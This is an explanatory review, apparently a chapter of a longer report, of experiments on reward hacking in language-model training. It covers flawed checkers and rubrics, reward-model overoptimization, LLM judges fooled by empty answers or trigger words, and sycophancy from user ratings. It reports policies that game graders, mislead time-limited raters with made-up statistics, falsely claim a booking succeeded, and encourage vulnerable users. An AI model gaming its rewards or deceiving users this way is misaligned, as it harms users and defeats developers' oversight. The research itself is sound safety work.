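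An extreme version rejected every answer in English, so at first almost no right answer earned a reward. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repeated English words that confused the language-detection program. Both then got better at the sums. The exact checker counts this as success, although a user who wanted a readable English answer might not. A policy can avoid a grading error only if the grader accepts some right answers. If the grader rejects every answer to a certain type of question, the policy can't learn that type at all.

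Systematic false positives had worse effects. When the checker accepted near misses, accuracy levelled off well below that of clean training. By about step 50 the checker was accepting nearly every wrong answer, so the rewards no longer distinguished between rollouts. When the word "Certainly" triggered the false positives, the policy put it at the start of mostly correct reasoning, and learning stalled in the same way. When "python" was the trigger, accuracy collapsed because the policy learned to write Python-like code, which it couldn't run, followed by a made-up result.

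The checker's error rate before training did not predict these outcomes. Accepting half of all wrong answers at random lowered scores by 3 to 6 points, while the "python" rule, which initially accepted very few wrong answers, destroyed the policy's ability to do the task. In another experiment, the checker accepted near misses only if they were too high, or only if they were too low. Each of these one-sided rules accepts strictly fewer wrong answers than a rule that accepts both kinds, yet they led to worse results, especially for OLMo. When both kinds are accepted, the right answer is still in the middle of the accepted range, whereas a one-sided rule probably trains the policy to overestimate or underestimate.

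### Conditional advantage

To explain why some triggers cause a plateau and others a collapse, Egashira and colleagues defined the conditional advantage of a trigger *t*:

*C*(*t*) = the average true advantage of the outputs that contain *t*

The true advantage is the advantage GRPO would assign to an output if the exact checker had scored it. If half the answers are right, each right answer has a true advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. A phrase's conditional advantage is the average true advantage of the outputs that contain it. If 60% of those outputs are right, the conditional advantage is 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2. If 30% are right, it is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4.

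They then trained about 60 policies, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Four examples show the pattern.

| Phrase | Share of outputs before training | Conditional advantage | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

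Phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread along with correct answers. The checker eventually accepts every answer, so learning stops early, but the policy keeps what it has learned. A common phrase with a negative conditional advantage leads to collapse. When the phrase was "reason step by", the policy kept repeating its instructions and gave no answer. A rarer phrase with a negative conditional advantage, such as "let me verify", tends to disappear before training can reinforce it, because the policy is learning to write correct answers without it.

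Before training, a developer could estimate the conditional advantage from a sample of outputs with trusted labels, but only if they already knew the trigger. How exploitable a grader is also depends on the policy being trained. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during training, and the same faulty rule did it no harm.

Making the faulty rule less reliable also reduced the damage. When the checker accepted wrong answers containing "python" only 80% of the time, learning was much slower but didn't collapse completely. At 50%, the policy stopped exploiting the rule. Using the exact checker for some of the steps also helped, but much less against collapse than against a plateau.

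### Seven faulty graders and one exact one

Much of what developers want from a model involves the quality of its reasoning, which is harder to check than a sum. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where a program can score reasons exactly. A model with 4 billion parameters received a set of security rules and a request, such as sending an email, and had to explain why the rules allowed or blocked the request.

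Each request has ten features, including the user's role and whether the message contains passwords. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can check them all and find every smallest set of facts that settles a decision. For example, if a rule blocks any message that contains passwords and goes to a public website, those two facts are enough, and the user's role is irrelevant. The exact reward is high when an explanation cites all the facts in one such set and few irrelevant ones.

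The experimenters built seven faulty graders and measured the selection error of each, which is the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations, with a tie counting as half an error. A perfect grader has a selection error of 0, and a coin toss has 0.5. They also trained the model for 150 steps with each grader, starting from a true reward of 0.731. Where the table gives two results, they come from two runs. The experimenters measured the selection errors in the table after the training runs. They had also measured selection errors before any training, without the LLM judge, and the other graders ranked in nearly the same order.

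| Grader | Flaw | Selection error | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Outcome only | Checks the decision but not the reasons | 0.453 | 0.714 |
| Sufficiency | Checks that the cited facts settle the decision, but ignores surplus ones | 0.209 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | Checks for the necessary facts, but ignores surplus ones | 0.193 | 0.692 |
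| Noisy reading | Has a 15% chance of misreading whether the text cites each feature | 0.192 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| LLM judge | Uses a small Claude model to identify the cited facts | 0.090 | 0.865 |
| Outdated rules | Lacks one of the security rules | 0.066 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Coarse categories | Can't tell some related facts apart | 0.036 | 0.844, 0.806 |

The sufficiency grader produced the clearest case of reward hacking. In the first run, it gave the trained policy a score of 0.940, while the true reward had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. The policy had learned to cite nearly everything. One explanation listed eight facts when three would have been enough. The explanations didn't get longer, so a developer who monitored only their length would have missed the problem.

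The outcome-only grader failed differently. Almost every explanation stated the right decision, so all the rollouts in a group usually got full marks, and 137 of the 150 steps gave the policy no learning signal.

A grader's scores can be far too high or too low overall without harming training, because GRPO uses only the differences between scores within a group. By the end of training, the graders with outdated rules gave the policy average scores of 0.619 and 0.458, far below its true reward, but they still ranked most explanations correctly.

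The LLM judge did no measurable harm either. It scored explanations too generously at the start of training, and the experimenters informally expected the policy to exploit this. Instead, the policy ended up doing as well as policies trained on the exact reward, which fits the low selection error the experimenters later measured for the judge. This was a single run with a single judge, which only had to identify the facts that an explanation cited. A program did the rest of the scoring. An LLM judge that assesses the overall quality of an answer can go wrong in many more ways.

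Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that graders that score too high on average are more dangerous than those that score too low. In the original runs, this holds only after adjusting for the number of steps in which the policy learned anything. Without the adjustment, the sufficiency grader and the noisy grader with a similar selection error did about the same damage. The difference was clearer when the experimenters repeated the training with different software. Compared with exact grading, the sufficiency grader lowered true reward by 0.083 and 0.093, and the noisy grader lowered it by 0.018 and 0.012.

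The size of the damage did not replicate. The sufficiency grader had originally reduced performance by an average of 0.218. In ten further comparisons, with different models and training setups, the reduction was between 0.017 and 0.096, and it was clearly distinguishable from chance in only seven. The experimenters tested several possible explanations for the gap, such as the model's numerical precision and the number of parameters they trained, but none accounted for it. Training on real, public security rules didn't help, because the task was so easy that even the exact grader gave no signal in 85 of 150 steps.

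Selection error is still useful to measure, since it needs no training run and was lowest for the graders that did little harm. But it depends on which explanations the experimenters compare. They had deliberately included some that cited every fact, so the test could show that the sufficiency grader overlooked surplus facts. They could also compute the true reward of each explanation without expert labels. For most tasks, a developer would need those labels and would have to guess in advance what a policy might exploit.

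### Small models and artificial tasks

Most of these experiments used models with between 0.5 and 9 billion parameters. The largest model was a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo, which Egashira and colleagues trained for 250 steps, and it showed the same pattern of delay, plateau and collapse. Far more capable models might solve such tasks without needing an exploit, or might find exploits that small models miss. In a relevant comparison by Arunkumar and colleagues, a model that began with weak explanations lost almost nothing under the sufficiency grader, but the same model lost 0.087 after more preparatory training.

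The tasks are also much simpler than the work that developers want to reward. Sums and short Python problems leave little room for the disagreements about quality that human experts have. Most of the experiments also added only one kind of error at a time, and the effects of combined errors can be hard to predict. When Egashira and colleagues used a checker that rejected English answers but accepted wrong ones containing "Certainly", Qwen's learning was only delayed, while OLMo's accuracy collapsed. Zhang studied real test suites, which have persistent gaps that differ from task to task.

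Many of the results on random noise come from Qwen models, which may tolerate it unusually well. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) compares Qwen and Llama models trained with noisy rewards and attributes their differences to earlier training. The Qwen model had been trained on an extra trillion tokens of mathematics. After the researchers trained Llama on more mathematical text, it responded to reinforcement learning much as Qwen did. A noise level safe for one model may therefore be too high for another with less training in the subject.

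## Experiments that train against reward models and LLM judges

Learned reward models and LLM judges make errors that researchers did not introduce on purpose, and most of the tasks they are used for have no exact grader to reveal those errors. The LLM judge that Arunkumar and colleagues tested did no measurable harm, but it had an unusually narrow task. Researchers who study graders that score whole answers usually treat a stronger model's judgments as the true reward.

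### Overoptimizing a reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and called its scores "gold". They had this model choose the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict those choices and used them as proxies for the gold model.

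The experimenters then optimized a language model's answers against each proxy, both with reinforcement learning and with best-of-*n* sampling, in which the model writes *n* answers and the experimenters keep the one with the highest proxy score. In one best-of-*n* example, the prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, the proxy's top choice was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, it was an answer about a tornado, with a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. Out of 30,000, it was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. Results for a single question are erratic, so the trend appears only in averages over many questions.

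To measure how far optimization had moved the answers from the starting policy, Gao and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = the sum over all outputs of (new probability) × ln(new probability / old probability)

The KL divergence is zero if the policy has not changed. In the sorting example, the faulty function had a starting probability of 0.1, so a policy that always writes it has a KL divergence of ln 10, or 2.3, and a chi-squared divergence of 9. For best-of-*n* sampling, the KL divergence is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is 5.9 when *n* is 1,000.

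With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the average gold score:

best-of-*n*: gold score = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: gold score = *d*(α − β ln *d*)

The score starts at 0, the average for the unoptimized policy. The coefficient α describes the early improvement, and β describes how strongly further optimization counteracts it. The best-of-*n* curve has a slope of α − 2β*d*, so it peaks at *d* = α/(2β), where its height is α²/(4β).

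With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the gold score peaks at 1, or one standard deviation above the starting average. This happens at *d* = 2, a KL divergence of 4, which corresponds to choosing from about 147 answers. Choosing from more answers lowers the gold score even though the proxy score keeps rising, and at *d* = 4 the gold score is back at the starting average. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000.

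The decline suggests that the proxies' errors were not simply random. If a proxy score were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, the true reward would keep rising with the proxy score, but more slowly. If the noise and the true reward had equal variance, the true reward would rise half as much as the proxy score. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those the proxies were trained on. For instance, a reward model trained on data in which longer answers are better may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

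### What a bigger reward model and more data buy

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gold scores peaked later and higher. In the illustration, reducing β from 0.25 to 0.20 moves the peak from 147 answers to about 1,400 and raises the peak score from 1 to 1.25. Since a larger reward model costs more to run, the measured relationship between proxy size and β shows how much exploitability falls as the cost per label rises.

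More training data also helped, but it makes the proxy more expensive to build. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons brought no improvement, while training once on 8,000 different ones helped substantially.

A larger policy did not exploit the proxy more. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at almost the same KL divergence, with a similar gap between proxy and gold scores. But Gao and colleagues compared only these two sizes, and they warned that more capable models might manipulate a proxy in ways these could not. They also found that penalizing KL divergence during training worked no better than stopping early.

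The formulas also give an estimate of the benefit of the Qwen Team's remedy, rebuilding the grader as the policy improves. If a developer covers the distance *d* in *k* equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score rises by β*d* ln *k*. Doubling the number of rounds, and so the number of reward models to build, therefore always adds the same amount to the score. This is a calculation, not an experimental result, and it assumes that α and β stay the same across rounds.

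Gao and colleagues found no neat formula for the effect of data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) give one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-*n* sampling reached on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 answers per prompt.

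This peak rose in line with √(ln *M*), where *M* is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, that formula explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for ln *M*, 80.3% for √*M* and 57.1% for *M* itself. Returns diminish quickly under either logarithmic formula. At $1.30 per human comparison, going from 600 to 6,000 comparisons costs about $7,000. Going from 30,000 to 300,000 costs $351,000 and, under the √(ln *M*) formula, raises the peak by about four fifths as much.

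Aouad and colleagues also derived an upper limit on the gain in true reward:

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min(*K*, ln(1 + 2*pM*)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, *K* is the permitted KL divergence, and *p* is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The practical advice is to let *K* grow with the logarithm of *M*. A smaller *K* wastes some of the data, while a larger one can't raise the limit and risks overoptimization.

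The limit holds for every way of using the comparisons, but its derivation assumes that the rewards of different answers are independent, so the comparisons provide no information about answers outside them. Real reward models generalize to new answers, so they may exceed the limit. The limit therefore doesn't establish the frontier reading, in which a developer who buys fewer labels must accept a lower true reward. The fitted curve is better evidence of diminishing returns, but its basis is also limited. Aouad and colleagues used no human labels and didn't train a policy. They only selected or reweighted answers that an existing model had written.

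Both studies used another reward model as the gold standard, so their results can't show the effect of any error it shared with the proxies.

### Rules and models for marking mathematics

Researchers can directly compare programs and models as graders on mathematics problems with known answers. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*, collected 8,000 solutions to such problems and used GPT-4o to label each one right or wrong. On a sample of 200, its labels closely matched those of two people.

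Three widely used rule-based graders were right about over 99% of the answers they accepted, but they rejected 14% of correct answers on average and 22% on the hardest set of problems. For example, a rule may fail to recognize "180 minutes" as "3 hours". The graders rejected correct answers from stronger models more often, partly because those models solved problems whose answers were harder to compare.

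Huang and colleagues then built a hybrid grader. The rules graded each answer first, and a 1.5-billion-parameter language model with no special training as a grader rechecked the answers they rejected. In a GRPO run with a 7-billion-parameter policy, the average score on six mathematics benchmarks reached 58.3%, compared with 55.1% with the rules alone.

Fine-tuning the small model on verification made it more accurate. Among the answers that the rules had rejected, it now accepted 62% of the right ones instead of 49%, and its acceptances were more often correct. In reinforcement learning, however, the policy learned to submit single symbols or long stretches of gibberish, which the grader accepted. After about 450 steps the training reward rose sharply, but the share of answers that GPT-4o judged correct did not, and the policy's benchmark scores collapsed.

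Until then, training had gone well. The run's best version of the policy averaged 58.1%, nearly as high as with the original model. A developer who compared the rewards with an independent grader could have stopped training in time.

### Answers with no content

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) investigated this weakness in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* after their own training collapsed in a similar way, with a judge almost fifty times as large. They answered questions from five collections with ten responses that had no content, such as punctuation or a stock opening phrase, and gave the judges the correct answers for comparison. In the table, agreement with people is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

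| Judge | Agreement with people | Empty responses accepted, average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.88 | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.73 | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.81 | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, retrained on 160,000 graded answers | 0.91 | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, retrained on those and 20,000 near-empty answers | 0.90 | 0.1% | 2.9% |

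The larger Qwen and Llama judges agreed better with people on ordinary answers but accepted more empty ones. Across seven sizes of Qwen2.5, the false-positive rate (the share of empty answers accepted) did not rise steadily with size. The smallest model accepted the fewest empty answers, but its other verdicts were barely better than chance. The models with 7 and 14 billion parameters agreed well with people and had fairly few false positives, but the rate rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

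Retraining the judges almost eliminated the problem. Zhao and colleagues took an existing set of 160,000 graded answers and added the opening sentences of 20,000 solutions, all marked as wrong. The added examples included none of the ten test responses. The table shows that most of the improvement came from the existing set, even though its labels came from Qwen2.5-72B, one of the judges most easily fooled. These tests used only a fixed list of responses, whereas a policy in training can produce others that fool the judge.

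Extra computation at judging time was less reliable. When the judges reasoned in writing and took a majority vote over five attempts, average false positives fell from 66.8% to 50.9% for Qwen2.5-72B but rose from 12.6% to 40.4% for Qwen2.5-7B. Removing the question from the judge's instructions, which requires no extra computation, usually worked much better. Qwen2.5-72B's false positive rate fell from 87.6% to zero on one set of school problems and from 51.4% to 4.9% on one set of general questions, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on another. Zhao and colleagues caution that, for general questions, a judge often needs to see the question to assess the answer.

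### Predicting which flaw a policy will exploit

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predict which of a judge's flaws a policy will exploit first, using a measure called exposure:

exposure = (answers per training step) × (share of answers with the pattern) × (share of those that the judge wrongly accepts)

Suppose a policy writes 256 answers per step. If 2% of them contain a pattern that the judge accepts 60% of the time, the pattern earns about 3.1 rewards per step. A pattern that the judge accepts 90% of the time but that appears in only 1% of answers earns about 2.3. Training should favor the first pattern, even though the second is the worse flaw in the judge.

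Lyu and colleagues tested this with 14 answer patterns that contain no solution, seven judges and a 1.5-billion-parameter policy. The untrained policy produced these patterns only 19 times in 174,760 answers, so the team added controlled amounts of them to its fine-tuning data. They calculated every exposure before reinforcement learning began.

The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest false-positive rate in only 6 and the highest starting frequency in only 2. In these runs, empty answers made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning data, far more than a developer would expect to find. Six further runs used only two patterns each, at 3–3.8% of the data, and the policy again exploited the one with the higher exposure every time. When the experimenters blocked one pattern, the predictions were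 right in three runs out of four.

The method predicts only the first exploit. In several runs, once most of the policy's answers followed one pattern, another pattern that the judge accepted even more often replaced it.

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. This follows from GRPO's formula, which gives each accepted answer an advantage of +2 if the judge accepts 20% of a group's answers, but only +0.75 if it accepts 64%. An empty answer that the judge wrongly accepts therefore changes the policy much more when most real attempts fail. Developers usually want to train on problems that the policy can't yet solve reliably, so they can't easily avoid this.

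Exposure also explains why the fine-tuned grader was exploited more often than the original, despite being more accurate. Lyu and colleagues trained policies against both graders. The fine-tuned one was more accurate on the policy's ordinary answers (0.979 compared with 0.933), but it accepted a lone symbol as an answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original. On hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned grader in all three runs and the original in one.

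This kind of audit takes little compute. Auditing the judges took about 12 hours on a single GPU, compared with about 175 GPU-hours for the main experiment. But the audit covers only patterns that somebody has thought to list, and a larger policy may produce others. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers planted eight biases in rubric judges. Policies exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 steps, and took longer to exploit biases less related to the task.

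### Gaps in the rubric

An LLM judge with a rubric can misapply a criterion, or apply every criterion correctly and still reward a bad answer because the rubric is incomplete. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* separates these two failures using the weaker and stronger judges described earlier and a reference panel of three leading models.

To track the judges' errors, the experimenters compared versions of the policy 25 steps apart. They took the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected. With the weaker judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Under the weaker judge, the share rose about as much for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters as for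 the original policy with 7 billion.

Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes, though the weaker one made about seven times as many. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, when it implied something the criterion required it to state, or when it was merely on the right topic.

The experimenters looked for gaps in the rubric by having the panel of three models compare answers from before and after training with the stronger judge. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of medical prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

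The likely cause is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while 8.6% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. Rubric writers can list what a good answer should contain much more easily than all the ways it could be wrong or bloated. The experimenters didn't train with rebalanced rubrics, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

A better judge still reduced the loss in overall quality, from 2.26 points to 0.95 on medical questions and from 1.65 to 0.31 on science questions. But each combination of judge and subject had only one training run, and the verdicts without a rubric also came from language models.

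The policy itself provided a cheaper warning sign, which requires no outside judge. The experimenters had the policy answer with the rubric in view, then calculated how probable those answers would have been without the rubric. Over the course of training, this measure correlated with the panel's scores at 0.91 to 0.97. With the weaker judge, it stopped improving at about the same time as the panel's scores, while the judge's own scores kept rising. The measure can't detect problems that the rubric leaves out.

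### Is a costlier judge harder to exploit?

Within one family of models, a larger judge is usually harder to exploit. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small policies on school mathematics against judges of several sizes. The judges had to decide whether each result was correct from the solution alone, without a reference answer. The table shows the runs with the smaller policy, which solved 33% of new problems before training. Wang set each judge's threshold so that the judge initially accepted 80% of correct answers.

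| Judge | Wrong answers accepted at the start | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 | Policy's accuracy after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45% | 91% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 43% | 99% | 2% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 27% | 89% | 21% |

In every model family, the larger judge accepted fewer wrong answers before and during training. But the family mattered as much as the size, since the OLMo judge with 7 billion parameters did no better than a Qwen judge with 3 billion parameters.

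The best judge in the table only prevented a decline, but exact grading brought no clear gain for this small policy either. A policy with 1.5 billion parameters gained about 5 percentage points with exact grading but made no net gain with the best judge. Most of the wrong answers that the judges accepted were fluent solutions with a mistaken step. All the models were small, the judges gave one-word verdicts, and each combination had only two to four runs.

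These results agree with those of Gao and colleagues and with the comparison of rubric judges, but conflict with the results for judges that accepted empty answers. The difference in tasks may explain the conflict. A judge without a reference answer has to spot the mistake in a plausible solution, and larger models are better at mathematics. When a reference is provided, the judge only has to compare two results, but a large model may instead solve the problem itself, find that its own result matches the reference, and accept the response without properly reading it. The sharp drop in false positives when Zhao and colleagues removed the question fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

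Having judges reason before they give a verdict has also produced mixed results. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment in which policies exploited non-reasoning judges of every size. Policies trained against reasoning judges scored well with the gold judge too, winning 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark, but partly because their outputs exploited that judge as well. The added reasoning may only have made the exploitation harder to detect.

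Some small graders resisted exploitation well. Huang and colleagues tested a grader with half a billion parameters, trained to compare answers and give its verdict directly. It accepted at most 0.4% of the deceptive answers in each of the main categories they tested. Lyu and colleagues trained policies against the same grader, and none exploited it within 300 steps. For questions with short reference answers, these results are close to a counterexample to the Qwen Team's description of LLM judges. The evidence would be stronger if the grader had also resisted a more capable policy over a longer run.

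The retrained 7-billion-parameter judge also complicates the interpretation of these results as a trade-off frontier. It has about a tenth as many parameters as Qwen2.5-72B, yet it agreed slightly better with people and accepted almost no empty answers. The larger model was therefore a poor choice for this task, not an example of what a developer must accept in exchange for robustness.

For open-ended tasks, a developer can also pay to give the judge better evidence, for example by letting it use the product it grades. A better-informed judge would still be limited by its rubric. These experiments can't show how much better people would find the resulting answers, because the reference judges were also models.

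## Studies of training on human approval

In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team rates human expert review as both faithful and robust. Experts disagree with each other, which limits how faithful their reviews can be. The robustness of expert review is harder to judge, because most experiments have used cheaper kinds of approval, such as quick verdicts from hired raters or the thumbs and hearts that users click.

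### Raters with a few minutes per answer

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied whether training makes a model's mistakes harder for people to catch. In one task, the model answered a two-choice question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve an algorithmic problem. The true reward came from an answer key for the questions, which three to five people had settled without time limits, and from an average of 34 tests for each program.

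Training used automated rewards instead of having people score rollouts. The reward for the reading task came from a learned reward model, trained either on human judgments of similar arguments or on general chatbot preferences. The reward for programs came from the two easiest tests, because raters in a pilot study had mostly written a few simple tests. This program reward correlated with the raters' verdicts at 0.59, while the raters' verdicts correlated with one another at 0.63.

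Thirty-five freelancers then judged the reading answers, with the passage in front of them and three minutes per answer. Ten students judged the programs, which they could run, and had ten minutes per program. The raters saw outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. The last column of the table covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

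| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Training barely increased how often the outputs were correct. The trained models made up statistics to support their answers and wrote tangled programs that passed the raters' own tests. The students spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones, so carelessness doesn't explain their extra mistakes.

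In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reported serious faults in the training. The code cut each passage to 482 tokens, and 86–88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models never saw the passage. The policy therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and its reward could depend only on how convincing an argument sounded. When they reran the original training, the policy chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

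They then fixed the run that used the general reward model. They gave the policy and the reward model the full passage, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%; in the original study, it had stayed near 50%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, the policy learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. Wen and colleagues defended the missing information as realistic, since people with little time can't check long documents either.

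Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, and they retrained only one of the three policies, so the increase in the raters' errors is still a valid measurement of the models in that study. It shows that a policy trained with a poorly informed grader can mislead people who have a few minutes to check its work. But it is weak evidence that well-run training on human feedback has the same effect.

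### Thumbs and hearts

User ratings cost a developer almost nothing to collect. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured the effects of training a chatbot on them. Users of Meta's chatbot can react to a message with a heart, and do so for about one message in 1,000. The team trained a reward model to predict these hearts and combined it with two others, for helpfulness and safety. They then compared three versions of the chatbot on real users, with at least a million prompts per version.

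| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from real users | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, because people often give one at the end of a pleasant conversation. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to users who were still talking.

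The extra hearts came from real users, so the policy had not just found a flaw in the reward model. However, a 28% increase is only 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages, which is little evidence of what most users thought. The helpfulness score came from another reward model, and some of its decline may be due to the weighting rather than reward hacking, since a higher weight on hearts leaves less incentive to be helpful.

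In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had introduced a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but users in a small trial had liked it, and OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Because the update combined several changes, nobody can tell from this case how much harm the ratings did on their own.

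*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) describes two controlled experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict in their own lives. Participants rated flattering answers as better and trusted the flattering model more, although it made them less inclined to treat others considerately.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found a similar conflict in ordinary use of Anthropic's Claude. The study looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs or values, or lead the user to act against those values. A severe risk of distorted beliefs, the most common kind of severe risk, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 of 1.5 million conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received thumbs-up more often than average. The study measured potential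 rather than actual harm, and users may have had good reasons to like some of these answers.

The Qwen Team considers users relatively robust because they judge an answer by how useful it is. Users can do that only if they find out how useful the answer is before they rate it. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, and Sharma and colleagues found that the risks they measured were concentrated in areas such as relationships and health. A programmer can run suggested code within minutes, but someone who asks for advice about a marriage may not know for years whether it was good.

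### Users who are easier to please

Average ratings can also hide serious harm to a few people. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on ratings from simulated users played by other language models. It used KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimization), which makes well-rated outputs more probable and badly rated ones less probable. KTO suits user feedback because a user normally rates only one answer, and KTO, unlike GRPO, doesn't need several rollouts of the same task.

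In one setting, the policy tried to book a ticket and got an error the user couldn't see. It learned to say the booking had succeeded. In another, it acted as a therapist for users with harmful impulses, such as an urge to take drugs. When only 2% of these users gave good ratings for encouragement, the policy learned to recognize them from their background and encourage them, while treating everyone else appropriately. It did so even when the background didn't describe them as gullible. On standard tests for flattery and toxicity, this policy scored about the same as the untrained model.

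Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. In the booking task, however, the policy stopped lying about the booking and began talking users out of the trip.

These experiments show what a policy can learn if a few users reward harmful answers, but they don't measure how many real users would do so. Williams and colleagues did not use real people because of cost and ethical problems. They add that paid raters are harder to target individually because the policy usually has no information about them and can exploit only weaknesses that many raters share.

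### How far text can move people

Large experiments on persuasion give some idea of how strong such shared weaknesses might be. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people chatted with an AI system or a human about a political issue, usually for about 14 minutes. Elite debaters moved people's agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more. In a separate experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. AI systems raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

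The AI systems' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they provide. When they had to write as slowly and briefly as people, they did no better than debaters who had extra coaching. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims. People were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of false claims correlated at only 0.05 with their sense that the other side had made things up.

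The experiments measured opinions and donations, not grading. Political opinions have no correct answer to check against, and a rater whose job is to find errors may read more sceptically. The AI systems were also told to persuade, and had not been trained on these people's reactions. Still, a rater who can't check the facts in a long, confident answer faces a similar problem. The effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, but that would not help if a grader's label were used in training immediately.

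### Developers' replies as a reward

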